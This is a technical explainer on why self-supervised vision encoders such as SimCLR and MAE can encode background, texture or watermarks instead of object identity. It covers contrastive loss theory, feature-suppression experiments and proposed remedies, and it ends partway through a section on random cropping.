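# Why Self-Supervised Vision Models Can Encode Background and Texture Instead of Object Identity

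## How vision models learn without labels, and what they are meant to learn

In computer vision, self-supervised learning uses unlabelled images to train an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a vector. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, and a common encoder reduces them to 2,048 numbers. Those numbers are the image's representation, and a feature is any information about the image that they contain. Other software can use the vector to recognise animals or estimate distances instead of starting from raw pixels. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, describe the general aim as a compact and structured representation of high-dimensional data.

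The older way to train an encoder is with labelled images. People sort photographs into classes, and the network learns to predict the class. ImageNet, for example, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Labelling is slow and expensive, and labels are often scarce in fields such as histopathology and aerial imaging. Self-supervised learning instead uses a "pretext task", whose answers come from the data itself. For example, a network can be given a photograph with the colour removed and trained to predict the original colours. The task is used to shape the encoder, not because the predicted colours are needed. Training on a pretext task is called pretraining.

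Self-supervised learning works well enough that labels have lost much of their advantage. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 7 billion parameters by self-supervision. Object detection and image segmentation systems built on this encoder, with its weights frozen, outperformed specialised, fine-tuned ones.

Most current pretext tasks are forms of either joint embedding or reconstruction, to use the terms in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025). Joint embedding trains a model to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image, while reconstruction trains it to restore an image from a damaged version.

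### Matching two views

The best-known method for joint embedding is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR crops a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of a photograph's area and resizes it to a standard square. It then flips the crop left to right with probability 0.5, shifts its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue with probability 0.8, removes its colour with probability 0.2, and blurs it with probability 0.5. It repeats this procedure on the original photograph with new random choices. The two results are called views of the image, and together they form a positive pair.

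The encoder *f* turns each view into a representation *h*. A small extra network, the projection head *g*, turns *h* into a shorter vector *z*, and the training loss acts on *z*. A batch of *N* photographs yields 2*N* views. If views *i* and *j* come from the same photograph, the loss for that pair is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

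Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The denominator sums over every view in the batch except *i*. These views are the true partner *j* and the 2(*N* − 1) views of other photographs, each of which forms a negative pair with *i*. With 8,192 photographs in a batch, each view has 16,382 negatives. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to *j* being the partner of *i*, out of all these views, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1. Training averages the loss over all positive pairs, taking each pair in both orders.

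The temperature τ controls how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. At τ = 0.1, a partner whose cosine similarity is 0.2 higher than another candidate's is about 7.4 times as probable. At τ = 1, it is only about 1.2 times as probable.

This is a version of the contrastive loss InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) proposed in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* for predicting later parts of a signal from earlier ones. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes it as the standard contrastive objective. The 2018 paper also shows that the best score for a candidate *x*, given a context *c*, is proportional to *p*(*x*|*c*)/*p*(*x*), the factor by which the context makes that candidate more likely. In SimCLR the context is one view and the candidate is another, so anything the two views have in common can raise the ratio.

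Reducing the loss makes *z* insensitive to cropping, recolouring and blurring, a property called augmentation invariance. Recolouring is used because crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues suspected that a network could match them by colour alone.

After training, SimCLR discards the projection head and keeps the encoder *f*, because a linear classifier does more than 10% better on the encoder's output *h* than on the head's output *z*. The researchers' explanation is that the head removes whatever the alterations change, while *h* retains some of it. They tested this by adding rotation to the alterations and then training small networks to identify the rotation applied to each image. The networks were correct 67.6% of the time from *h* and 25.6% of the time from *z*, where guessing gives 25%. So even within one model, whether the representation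 contains a particular kind of information depends on which layer the researcher examines.

Negative pairs prevent collapse, in which the encoder returns the same vector for every image. Such an encoder would make all positive pairs agree perfectly, but under InfoNCE it does no better than guessing because the negative pairs agree just as well. Some later methods avoid collapse without negatives. In BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), an "online" network learns to predict the output of a "target" network for the other view, using an additional small network called the predictor. The target's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's weights. The loss does not rule out collapse, and the paper offers only a hypothesis about why it doesn't happen, but removing either the predictor or the target network cut accuracy on ImageNet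 from 72.5% to 0.3% or less. DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), has a similar pair, a student and a teacher, whose outputs are probability distributions. It prevents collapse by centring the teacher's output so that no single entry dominates and sharpening it so that it does not flatten out. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to predict from a fragment what the teacher computes from most of the image.

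### Filling in hidden patches

The masked autoencoder (MAE) of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, needs no second view. It divides a 224-by-224 image into a grid of 196 square patches and hides most of them at random, by default 75%. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that handles an image as a set of patches with known positions, and it processes only the 49 patches that remain. A smaller network, the decoder, then takes the encoded patches along with a placeholder for each missing one and outputs pixel values for the gaps. The loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches:

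$$L = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{P} \, \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

*M* is the set of hidden patches and |*M*| is their number, here 147. The vector *x*ᵢ lists the true pixel values of patch *i*, *x̂*ᵢ lists the predicted ones, and *P* is the number of values in a patch (768 for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours). He and colleagues left visible patches out of the loss purely because counting all pixels lowered accuracy by about half a point. After training, they discard the decoder and give the encoder whole images.

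Collapse is not a risk here because a decoder cannot rebuild different images from a constant vector. The method also needs little or no augmentation beyond masking. Some recent systems combine the two families. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, as combining view matching with masked patch prediction, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for each hidden patch rather than the patch's pixels.

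### The cow and the grass

Object identity here means the kind of object a picture shows. In a photograph of a cow standing on grass, it is "cow", as opposed to "horse" or "tractor", regardless of which individual cow it is. The background is everything outside the cow's outline, such as the grass, a fence and the sky. Texture is local surface pattern, such as the short hair of the hide or the blades of grass. If someone cut the picture into small tiles and shuffled them, the texture would still be recognisable, but the shape of the cow would be lost.

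A nuisance factor is anything in an image that can vary without changing which object it shows, such as the background, lighting or camera. Texture is harder to classify because a cow's hide is fairly good evidence that the animal is a cow, but its color and pattern vary from cow to cow. Whether a factor is a nuisance also depends on what the user wants to know. For example, grass is a nuisance when identifying cows but useful when mapping land use from aerial images.

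Neither formula contains a term for the cow. Two views of the photograph may share the cow, but they very probably share the grass, and a hidden patch of grass adds to the reconstruction error just as a hidden patch of cow does. Identity is also a small part of what an encoder could record. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, whereas a label picked from 1,024 categories contains ten. Researchers hope that those ten bits help so much with the pretext task that the encoder learns to compute them without labels. They have not yet settled in theory whether this happens, and Esser and colleagues list what representations can be learned from augmented data among the open problems.

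A shortcut is a feature that solves the training task, also called the pretext task, without the ability the task was meant to teach. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016) defines shortcuts as the use of information that helps with the pretext task but not with a target task such as object detection. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on what the model will later be used for. If an encoder could match every pair of views by their grass, it might never learn to detect cows. This would be an example of feature suppression, the failure to learn one predictive feature because another already solves the task.

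### Testing what an encoder has learned

Researchers usually check a representation with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, compute the representation of every image in a labelled dataset, and train a linear classifier on those representations. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and predicts the class with the highest sum. Because it can only compute weighted sums, high accuracy on new images is good evidence that the encoder has already separated the classes.

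Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a representation can contain information that a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, cannot extract. In a speech experiment by van den Oord and colleagues, a linear probe identified phones (the individual sounds of speech) with 64.6% accuracy. A probe with one hidden layer reached 72.5% on the same frozen features.

Fine-tuning, the main alternative, continues training the whole network, including the pretrained encoder, on the labelled task. Scores are generally higher, but they measure how good a starting point the encoder was, which can be quite different from what it had encoded before fine-tuning. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, a large SimCLR encoder reached 60.0% with a linear probe and 92.1% after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also trained the same architecture on the car labels from random weights and got 91.3%,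 so the fine-tuned score on that dataset provides almost no evidence about the pretrained features.

Both procedures are also so sensitive to settings such as the learning rate that Caron and colleagues added a third test, which requires no further training. For each image, it finds the labelled images with the nearest representations, usually the nearest 20, and assigns the class that wins a weighted vote among them.

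### Colour fringes and watermarks

Researchers worried about shortcuts before SimCLR and MAE. In 2015, Doersch, Gupta and Efros, in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, took pairs of neighbouring patches from photographs and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. Recognising a cat's ear and a cat's nose should help the network work out that the ear belongs above and to the left of the nose. They foresaw that lines and textures continuing from one patch into the next could also reveal the answer, so they left a gap of half a patch between the two and shifted each patch by up to seven pixels.

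Even so, a search for patches with similar features returned some matches from the same position in other photographs, whatever the patches depicted. The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different wavelengths slightly differently, and in some cameras this shrinks one colour channel, commonly green, towards the centre of the image. The resulting green and magenta fringes indicate where on the lens a patch came from, so the model can work out the relative position of two patches without recognising what they depict.

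To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the green-magenta component of the colours raised the error to 0.321, eliminating more than half of the network's advantage over guessing the centre. Some of the remaining advantage may come from selecting the best tenth of images. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) notes that aberration varies between lenses, so the cue was imperfect, but the network could still learn it.

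The jigsaw task, in which a network works out the arrangement of shuffled image tiles, had the same weakness. The network could also match neighbouring tiles by their similar brightness and contrast, or by edges that continue from one tile to the next. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* addresses these problems by normalising each tile separately, leaving gaps between tiles, and mixing greyscale images into the training set.

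In rotation prediction, the network receives an image turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has to identify the angle. This is meant to teach it what objects such as cows look like upright. But many photographs carry a logo or a watermark, and the network can identify the angle from the lettering alone. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) treats color fringes and watermarks as the same problem, in which encoders quickly learn to exploit low-level cues and then fail to learn useful semantic features. Researchers had mostly designed a separate fix by hand for each shortcut, so the paper proposes a general method for reducing the damage.

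Those fixes helped. With the colour cue suppressed, pretraining on patch position raised Doersch and colleagues' object detection score from 39.8 to as much as 46.3, so the task could teach something about objects, though pretraining on ImageNet labels gave 54.2. But someone has to notice a shortcut before they can fix it, and a lens fringe is easier to rule out than a field of grass, which is a legitimate part of the picture. Where today's encoders favour grass over cow, the competing explanations are the loss that matches views, the crops and training images, the use of pixels as the target, and the way researchers read the features afterwards.

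## The view that matching two views rewards any feature they share

One explanation is that the problem comes from the loss itself. InfoNCE, the contrastive loss used in SimCLR, falls whenever the encoder gets better at picking out an image's other view, whichever shared feature it uses. If the grass in a photo of a cow is enough to match the two views, encoding the cow as well barely lowers the loss.

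### How many bits the task is worth

Mutual information quantifies "almost no further reward" by measuring, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For two views *v*₁ and *v*₂, the mutual information *I*(*v*₁; *v*₂) is the average of log₂ [*p*(*v*₂|*v*₁)/*p*(*v*₂)] over true pairs. Van den Oord and colleagues identified the ratio inside the logarithm as the best score under InfoNCE.

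Suppose the encoder has to find the partner of *v*₁ among *K* candidates. Without *v*₁ it can only guess, so its uncertainty about which candidate is the partner is log *K*. Using *v*₁ reduces this uncertainty, but *v*₁ is related to the candidates only through its partner, so the reduction is at most *I*(*v*₁; *v*₂). The average loss *L* cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains, which means that *L* ≥ log *K* − *I*(*v*₁; *v*₂). Researchers usually write this the other way round:

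$$I(v_1; v_2) \ge \log K - L$$

*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) bases its account of contrastive learning on this bound. The bound does not depend on what the shared information is about, so a bit of information about the grass can lower the loss as much as a bit about the cow.

Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the bound also implies that the task can reward at most log *K* of shared information. With 1,024 candidates, that limit is 10 bits, and two views of a photograph may share far more.

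Suppose an ideal encoder records only which of *m* equally likely types an image belongs to. Each of the 1,023 wrong candidates has the same type as the partner with probability 1/*m*, so on average 1,023/*m* of them share its type. The encoder divides its probability evenly among these and the true partner, so its expected loss is at most log₂(1 + 1,023/*m*) bits.

| What the encoder records | Number of types (*m*) | Expected loss, at most (bits) |
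|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Whether the background is grass or not | 2 | 9.0 |
| The object's class | 1,000 | 1.02 |
| The type of background | 32,768 | 0.044 |
| The object's class and the type of background | 32,768,000 | under 0.0001 |

Fifteen independent yes-or-no properties distinguish 32,768 types of background (2¹⁵). An encoder that has learned them has already lowered the loss by more than 9.95 of the 10 available bits. Learning the object as well could lower it by at most another 0.044 bits, and training adjusts the network's weights only to the extent that this lowers the loss.

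The order of learning matters too. An encoder that learned the 1,000 object classes first could still have about one bit left to gain, so the background would remain worth learning.

The benefit of larger batches grows slowly. SimCLR's batch of 8,192 photographs gives each view 16,383 candidates, which raises the ceiling to 14 bits and the object's maximum contribution to about 0.58 bits. Each additional bit of background information cancels the gain from doubling the batch.

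The example assumes that the background type is independent of the object and always recognisable in both views. Neither is quite true of photographs, where cows tend to stand on grass and a tight crop may contain no grass.

### Keeping what the views share

Tian and colleagues call an encoder *f* sufficient if it keeps all the information that *v*₁ contains about the other view, *v*₂, so that *I*(*f*(*v*₁); *v*₂) = *I*(*v*₁; *v*₂). A minimal sufficient encoder does this while keeping as little information about *v*₁ as possible. If both views contain the cow and the grass but only *v*₁ contains a fence post, a minimal sufficient encoder keeps information about the cow and the grass and drops whatever is specific to the post.

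Under this definition, a sufficient encoder still keeps the information about the cow. The mutual-information argument therefore explains why an encoder would keep the background, but not, by itself, why it would lose the object. An encoder loses the object only if training stops short of sufficiency, and the bits example shows how little the loss penalises this when the number of candidates is finite.

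If the encoder does keep exactly what the views share, the remedy is to control what they share. This is the InfoMin principle, which Tian and colleagues state as a proposition. For a task with label *y* and original image *x*, the best views are those that minimise *I*(*v*₁; *v*₂) subject to

$$I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

Each view must retain all the information the image contains about the label, but the two views should share as little else as possible, because sharing more brings in nuisance factors.

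The researchers looked for this optimum by cutting pairs of 64-by-64-pixel patches from high-resolution photographs and varying the distance between them. As the distance grew, the estimated mutual information fell, while linear-probe accuracy on two small image-classification datasets rose and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels. Stronger augmentation designed on the same principle reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

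The principle is hard to apply because *y* is unknown during pretraining. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) object to it on these grounds in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*. They prove that a minimal sufficient representation contains less information about a downstream task *T* than *v*₁ does, by exactly *I*(*v*₁; *T*|*v*₂), the task-relevant information in *v*₁ that the other view does not share. They therefore propose the opposite correction, making the representation retain more about its own input, for example by adding a term that rewards reconstructing the image.

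Both papers argue that the content two views share determines what contrastive learning keeps. They disagree on whether reducing that shared content is safe, which depends on how the learned representation will be used.

### A digit in front of a photograph

Tian and colleagues also tested the argument by controlling what two views had in common. They made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph from STL-10, a dataset with ten classes of object. Each frame had three factors: the digit, its position, and the background. The first view was a run of frames, and the second was a single later image that kept some of the factors and drew the others at random. After contrastive training, they fitted a linear probe for each factor. Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90% for both digits and backgrounds.

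| What the two views shared | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 4.0 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| Digit and background | 88.2 | 53.9 | 16.3 |
| Digit, position and background | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |
| *Supervised training, for comparison* | 3.4 | 45.3 | 0.9 |

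When the two views shared the digit and its position, the digit error was 14.5%. When they also shared the background, it rose to 88.8%, which is almost chance, although the digit was just as visible and just as useful for matching as before. The digit had a similar effect on position, since the position error was no lower when the views shared both digit and position than when they shared the digit alone.

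Tian and colleagues suggest that the model may encode the background instead of the digit because the background carries more bits. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since identifying one photograph among 100,000 takes about 17 bits and identifying one digit among ten takes about 3.3. But the same photograph also filled the background of both views, which made it a far more dependable cue than two different patches of a real field would be.

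### Optimal encoders that ignore a feature

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows that feature suppression can persist even with unlimited negatives. A larger batch therefore may not solve the problem, even though with enough candidates the background alone could not distinguish all of them.

They define an encoder as suppressing a feature, such as shape, if its outputs have the same distribution whatever the shape is. The encoder distinguishes shape if it always maps different shapes to separate regions of the output space.

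InfoNCE uses only the direction of each output vector, so the outputs can be treated as points on a sphere. As the number of negatives grows, the loss approaches a sum of two parts. One part measures the distance between the two views of each image and is lowest when they coincide. The other penalises crowding and is lowest when the images spread evenly over the sphere. Suppose that colour and shape vary independently and that each is itself spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension. An encoder that outputs only the colour then minimises both parts, as does one that outputs only the shape, because each gives both views of an image the same vector and covers the sphere evenly.

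This reasoning underlies their Proposition 1, which states that for any feature, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible loss. An encoder can therefore suppress a feature even when training succeeds. But the proposition shows only that the loss permits suppression, not which feature an actual network will drop. It also relies on an idealised case in which each feature alone is rich enough to fill the output space.

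Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of synthetic images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten options for each. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to have lower error on colour but higher error on shape and texture. On photographs with copies of a handwritten digit pasted over them, encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at recognising the digit and worse at recognising the object, though this comparison covered only seven encoders.

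In this second test, the model encoded the digit more strongly than the photograph, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found. How easily a model learns digits evidently depends on how they are presented. The results probably differed because each image contained several copies of the digit, so any crop was likely to include one.

The researchers then made the matching task harder by lowering the temperature τ, which gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the image, and by sampling more of these "hard" negatives. When the task was easy, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Making it harder improved how they represented shape and texture but made colour worse.

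Proposition 2 explains why an encoder can lose old features as it learns new ones. If an image, its partner and all its negatives have the same colour, then colour cannot help to find the partner, and every encoder that minimises the limiting loss on such examples suppresses colour. Hard negatives resemble the image in whatever features the encoder already uses, so concentrating on them pushes the encoder towards new features but stops rewarding it for keeping the old ones.

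Implicit feature modification, the remedy that Robinson and colleagues propose, tries to avoid this exchange by weakening the features in use without discarding them. During training it moves the partner's vector slightly away from the image's vector and moves every negative slightly towards it. Let *s*⁺ be the similarity to the partner and *s*ᵢ⁻ the similarity to negative *i*. The modified loss is

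$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

and training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. Dividing top and bottom by the first term shows that each negative now counts e^(2ε/τ) times. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, that is 2.7 times. With τ = 0.05, it is about 55 times. The effect resembles a larger pool of candidates, so an encoder that has already matched the views by colour still has something to gain from shape.

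The method improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together on Trifeature at all three temperatures tested. The gain was much smaller on real photographs, where accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at best. Either the method relieves only part of the suppression in real photographs, or the usual augmentations leave less suppression to relieve.

### Why easy features win

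If the loss does not favour one feature over another, some other factor must determine which one the encoder represents. In the Trifeature experiments, a linear probe could already recover colour well from an untrained encoder with random weights, whereas shape had to be learned.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, measured how little of an easy feature is enough to stop a model from learning other features. They added channels to each image, alongside red, green and blue, that encoded a random number in binary. Every pixel of an added channel had the same value, and the augmentations did not change these channels, so both views of an image carried the same number. SimCLR could then match views by using the number.

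On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, adding fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the photograph completely. Changing the batch size or the form of the contrastive loss did not prevent this. Lowering the temperature helped slightly but also reduced accuracy when there were no added bits.

Part of the explanation is that the reward is limited. Chen, Luo and Li trained a network with only the part of the loss that spreads images apart, and found that it stopped improving after a few bits of variation. They concluded that the batch has to grow exponentially as the number of bits grows linearly. Thirty bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, which is larger than most datasets.

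This cannot be the whole explanation, because in preliminary tests BYOL also performed worse with the added bits, and it has no negatives and so no pool of candidates to exhaust. A variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, was affected far less. Reconstructing the random number does not reduce the error on the rest of the image.

A second experiment used digits instead of artificial channels. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit onto each ImageNet photograph in nine fixed places and varied how many different digit images they used. As they used more digit images, SimCLR's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising ImageNet classes. The digits barely affected a network trained on the ImageNet labels.

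The third experiment used digits for both features. Each image contained two digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. After training, a linear probe tested each digit size with a single digit on the canvas.

| Width of the larger digit (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit, SimCLR with τ = 0.2 (%) | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
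| Small digit, SimCLR with τ = 0.05 (%) | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| Small digit, supervised (%) | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Small digit, untrained network (%) | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

At τ = 0.2, accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to that of an untrained network, while accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99%. The lower temperature delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Supervised training with the same architecture and crops stayed at 99%, so the small digit was large enough for the network to learn.

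In supervised training, each digit's label rewards the model for learning that digit, regardless of what else is in the picture. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) proves a related result for linear models. Supervised training on data with irrelevant noisy features can match training on the important features alone, provided there is enough data or the augmentations resemble the noise.

Random cropping, as well as the loss, may explain why SimCLR dropped the small digit. A random crop is more likely to include part of a large digit than part of a small one, so the large digit was also the more reliable cue. The experiment shows that SimCLR can drop a feature that training with labels would have preserved, but it does not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the crops.

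### What the optimiser prefers

A theory of suppression should explain why training tends to find an encoder that drops a feature when encoders that keep it reach the same loss. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) explains this for a simple linear model. Each example in its data is a sum of independent features plus noise. One feature gives the class, such as dog or cat, another gives the subclass, such as fluffy or not fluffy, and a third is irrelevant, such as grass or forest behind the animal.

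The first theorem on suppression concerns an encoder whose *p* output dimensions are too few to hold every feature. A feature's variance measures how strongly it separates the examples. If the class feature's variance is not among the *p* largest in the theorem's list, then with high probability some encoder reaches the lowest possible loss and still represents the class, but the encoder that reaches this loss with the smallest weights does not represent the class at all.

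The list contains every feature's variance and one additional entry equal to 1. An irrelevant feature that appears in only a few images has a lower overall variance because it doesn't separate the remaining images from each other. So in this model, a background suppresses the class when the background is common and distinctive and the output lacks the capacity to encode both the background and the class.

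The smallest-weights solution matters because gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and having small weights is one kind of simplicity. Xue and colleagues supported the theorem with numerical tests in which a linear model trained by gradient descent lost the class feature once an irrelevant feature's variance exceeded that of the class. They acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent favours small weights in problems of this kind. The theorem can guide expectations about deep networks, but it doesn't prove how they behave.

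The theorem suggests using a larger output. In a test with two random bits added to CIFAR-10 photographs, the narrowest network reached 34.4% accuracy on the ten classes and the widest reached 76.7%. Some of that increase may come from the wider network's greater capacity.

A larger output does not help when there are so many possible backgrounds that every training image has its own, and augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature but leaves the background intact. A second theorem shows that the smallest-weights encoder then loses the class feature at any output size. This case is closer to Tian and colleagues' moving digits, and arguably to ordinary photographs, where no two backgrounds look quite alike. Xue and colleagues conclude that the augmentations have to disrupt the distinctive irrelevant feature.

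SimCLR's recolouring already does this for colour. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) makes the same point about low-level image statistics in general, arguing that with weak augmentation, encoding them is enough to satisfy the objective, and training encourages the model to learn other features only when they are not enough. But recolouring a field does not remove its grass blades, horizon or fence.

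### Eight digits at once

The best evidence against a simple version of this account comes from the same paper as the random-bits experiment. Chen, Luo and Li placed between one and sixteen digits of equal size on a canvas, trained SimCLR on these images, and tested the features on single digits. Accuracy was 98.9% with either one digit per training image or eight in random positions, and 96.4% with sixteen. A network with random weights scored 18%.

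This result would be surprising if an encoder learned only as much as it needed. Three or four digits are enough to tell apart a thousand or more images, so most of the eight were redundant. They did not suppress one another, probably because they were all the same kind of feature. The weights that recognize one digit can also recognize the others, and since random crops remove different digits each time, the network cannot rely on any particular one. Suppression seems to require one feature to be larger, simpler or better preserved than the other.

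The probe used images with a single digit, so high accuracy shows that the encoder learned to recognise digits, but not that the vector for an image with eight digits encodes all of them.

Chen, Luo and Li also took a SimCLR network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and grouped the features inside it for small image regions by similarity. The groups tended to follow objects and their parts, such as a dog's face. ImageNet photographs mostly show one large central object, which favours this outcome, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that matching views always teaches a network the background at the object's expense.

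All the clearest cases of suppression involve artificial data. The random bits were identical at every pixel and unaffected by augmentation, the pasted digits appeared in nine places, and the moving digits shared a whole photograph. A natural background such as grass varies within a photograph, correlates with the animals that stand on it, and is missing from some crops. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic and explain that competing features are very hard to control in large natural datasets. These experiments show that the loss can let a background displace an object, but tests on natural images are needed to determine how often this happens in photographs.

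### Recent remedies

Researchers have continued to look for a loss or a sampling method that prevents suppression. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) trains the encoder in several stages and chooses the negatives in each new stage so that the encoder has to use features it has not yet learned. The method exploits the same effect as Robinson and colleagues' hard negatives but, unlike them, also preserves the features from earlier stages.

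Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, replace InfoNCE with a loss based on Fisher's discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding the directions that best separate groups. Each image and its two views count as one group. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{tr}\left((\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Sigma_B\right)$$

where Σ_W measures the spread between the two views of the same image, Σ_B measures the spread between images, and λ keeps the calculation stable. The trace adds up the separation over all directions in the output.

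In a simulation with two informative coordinates and sixteen of noise, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 85.3% accuracy on the new features and 58.0% on SimCLR's. Guessing would give 50%. The paper reports a single run. On a medical task, distinguishing one type of leukaemia from others, patient-level accuracy was 75.0% with the new features and 66.7% with SimCLR's, a difference of two of the 24 patients in the test group. Neither test included the kind of competing background discussed here.

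Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a stronger demonstration in *Zero-Flow Encoders*. They covered the top-left ninth of each image with a random patch that acted as a watermark unique to that image, and compared three methods. Their own method trains the encoder until the full second view provides no information about the first view beyond what the second view's representation provides. This is another form of the sufficiency condition, imposed directly instead of through a comparison among a finite number of candidates. An encoder that recorded only the watermark would not satisfy this condition.

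| Linear-probe accuracy (%) | STL-10, clean | STL-10, watermarked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.2 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 0.1 |
| Zero-flow encoder | 49.8 | 52.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Masked autoencoder | 55.5 | 56.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

The watermark reduced SimCLR to exactly the level of guessing on both datasets and barely affected the other two methods. Images reconstructed from SimCLR's features showed the watermark and little else, while those reconstructed from the zero-flow features also showed recognisable content. The zero-flow method therefore still encodes the shortcut feature, but it also encodes other content.

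On clean images, though, SimCLR did best of the three, beating the masked autoencoder by about 15 points on STL-10. The encoders were small and their ImageNet scores were far below those of full-sized models, so the ranking may not hold at scale. Still, SimCLR's results on clean images are a reason to try fixing the views before abandoning its loss, even though it failed completely with a watermark.

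Two recent proposals do this by changing the pairs. *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) pairs different photographs of the same kind of object, which usually have different backgrounds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cuts out the object, generates several new backgrounds for it, and treats two of the resulting images as a positive pair. The loss is the one SimCLR uses, but matching the grass no longer lowers it, because the two views have different grass. However, the second method needs an object detector and a segmentation model to build these pairs, so it has to separate the object from the background before the encoder starts learning.

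## The view that crops and training images decide what is learned

Matching views rewards any feature the views share, so changing what they share should change what the encoder learns. On this account, the background gets into the representation because of how researchers make the views and which photographs they use, not because anything is wrong with the loss. The moving-digit experiment of Tian and colleagues is good evidence for this. The loss was the same throughout, but the encoder failed to learn the digit whenever the views also shared a background photograph.

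Random cropping is the main way to vary the views of ordinary photographs, and whether two crops share an object depends on where the object is. ImageNet is object-centric, meaning that its images mostly show one large object near the centre. COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, has 7.3 labelled objects per image, compared with 1.7 in ImageNet. The same cropping code can therefore produce pairs that share an object on ImageNet but not on COCO.

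*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of harm. In contextual bias, the crops show different objects, such as a giraffe and a zebra, and training pulls their representations together. In background bias, training ties an object to its surroundings, such as a zebra to the savannah.

### What two crops have in common

A calculation shows how much the object's position matters. Suppose a photograph is a square of side 1 and each crop is a square covering 20% of its area, the smallest size in many contrastive methods. Each crop then has side √0.2, or about 0.447, so its left and top edges can each fall anywhere from 0 to 0.553.

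Suppose a cow fills a square of side 0.3 in the top-left corner. A crop of side 0.447 includes part of the cow only if its left and top edges are both within 0.3 of the image's left and top edges, which has probability (0.3/0.553)², or about 0.29. Two independent crops both include part of the cow with probability 0.29², or about 9%. Both crops always contain background, because each is larger than the cow's square.

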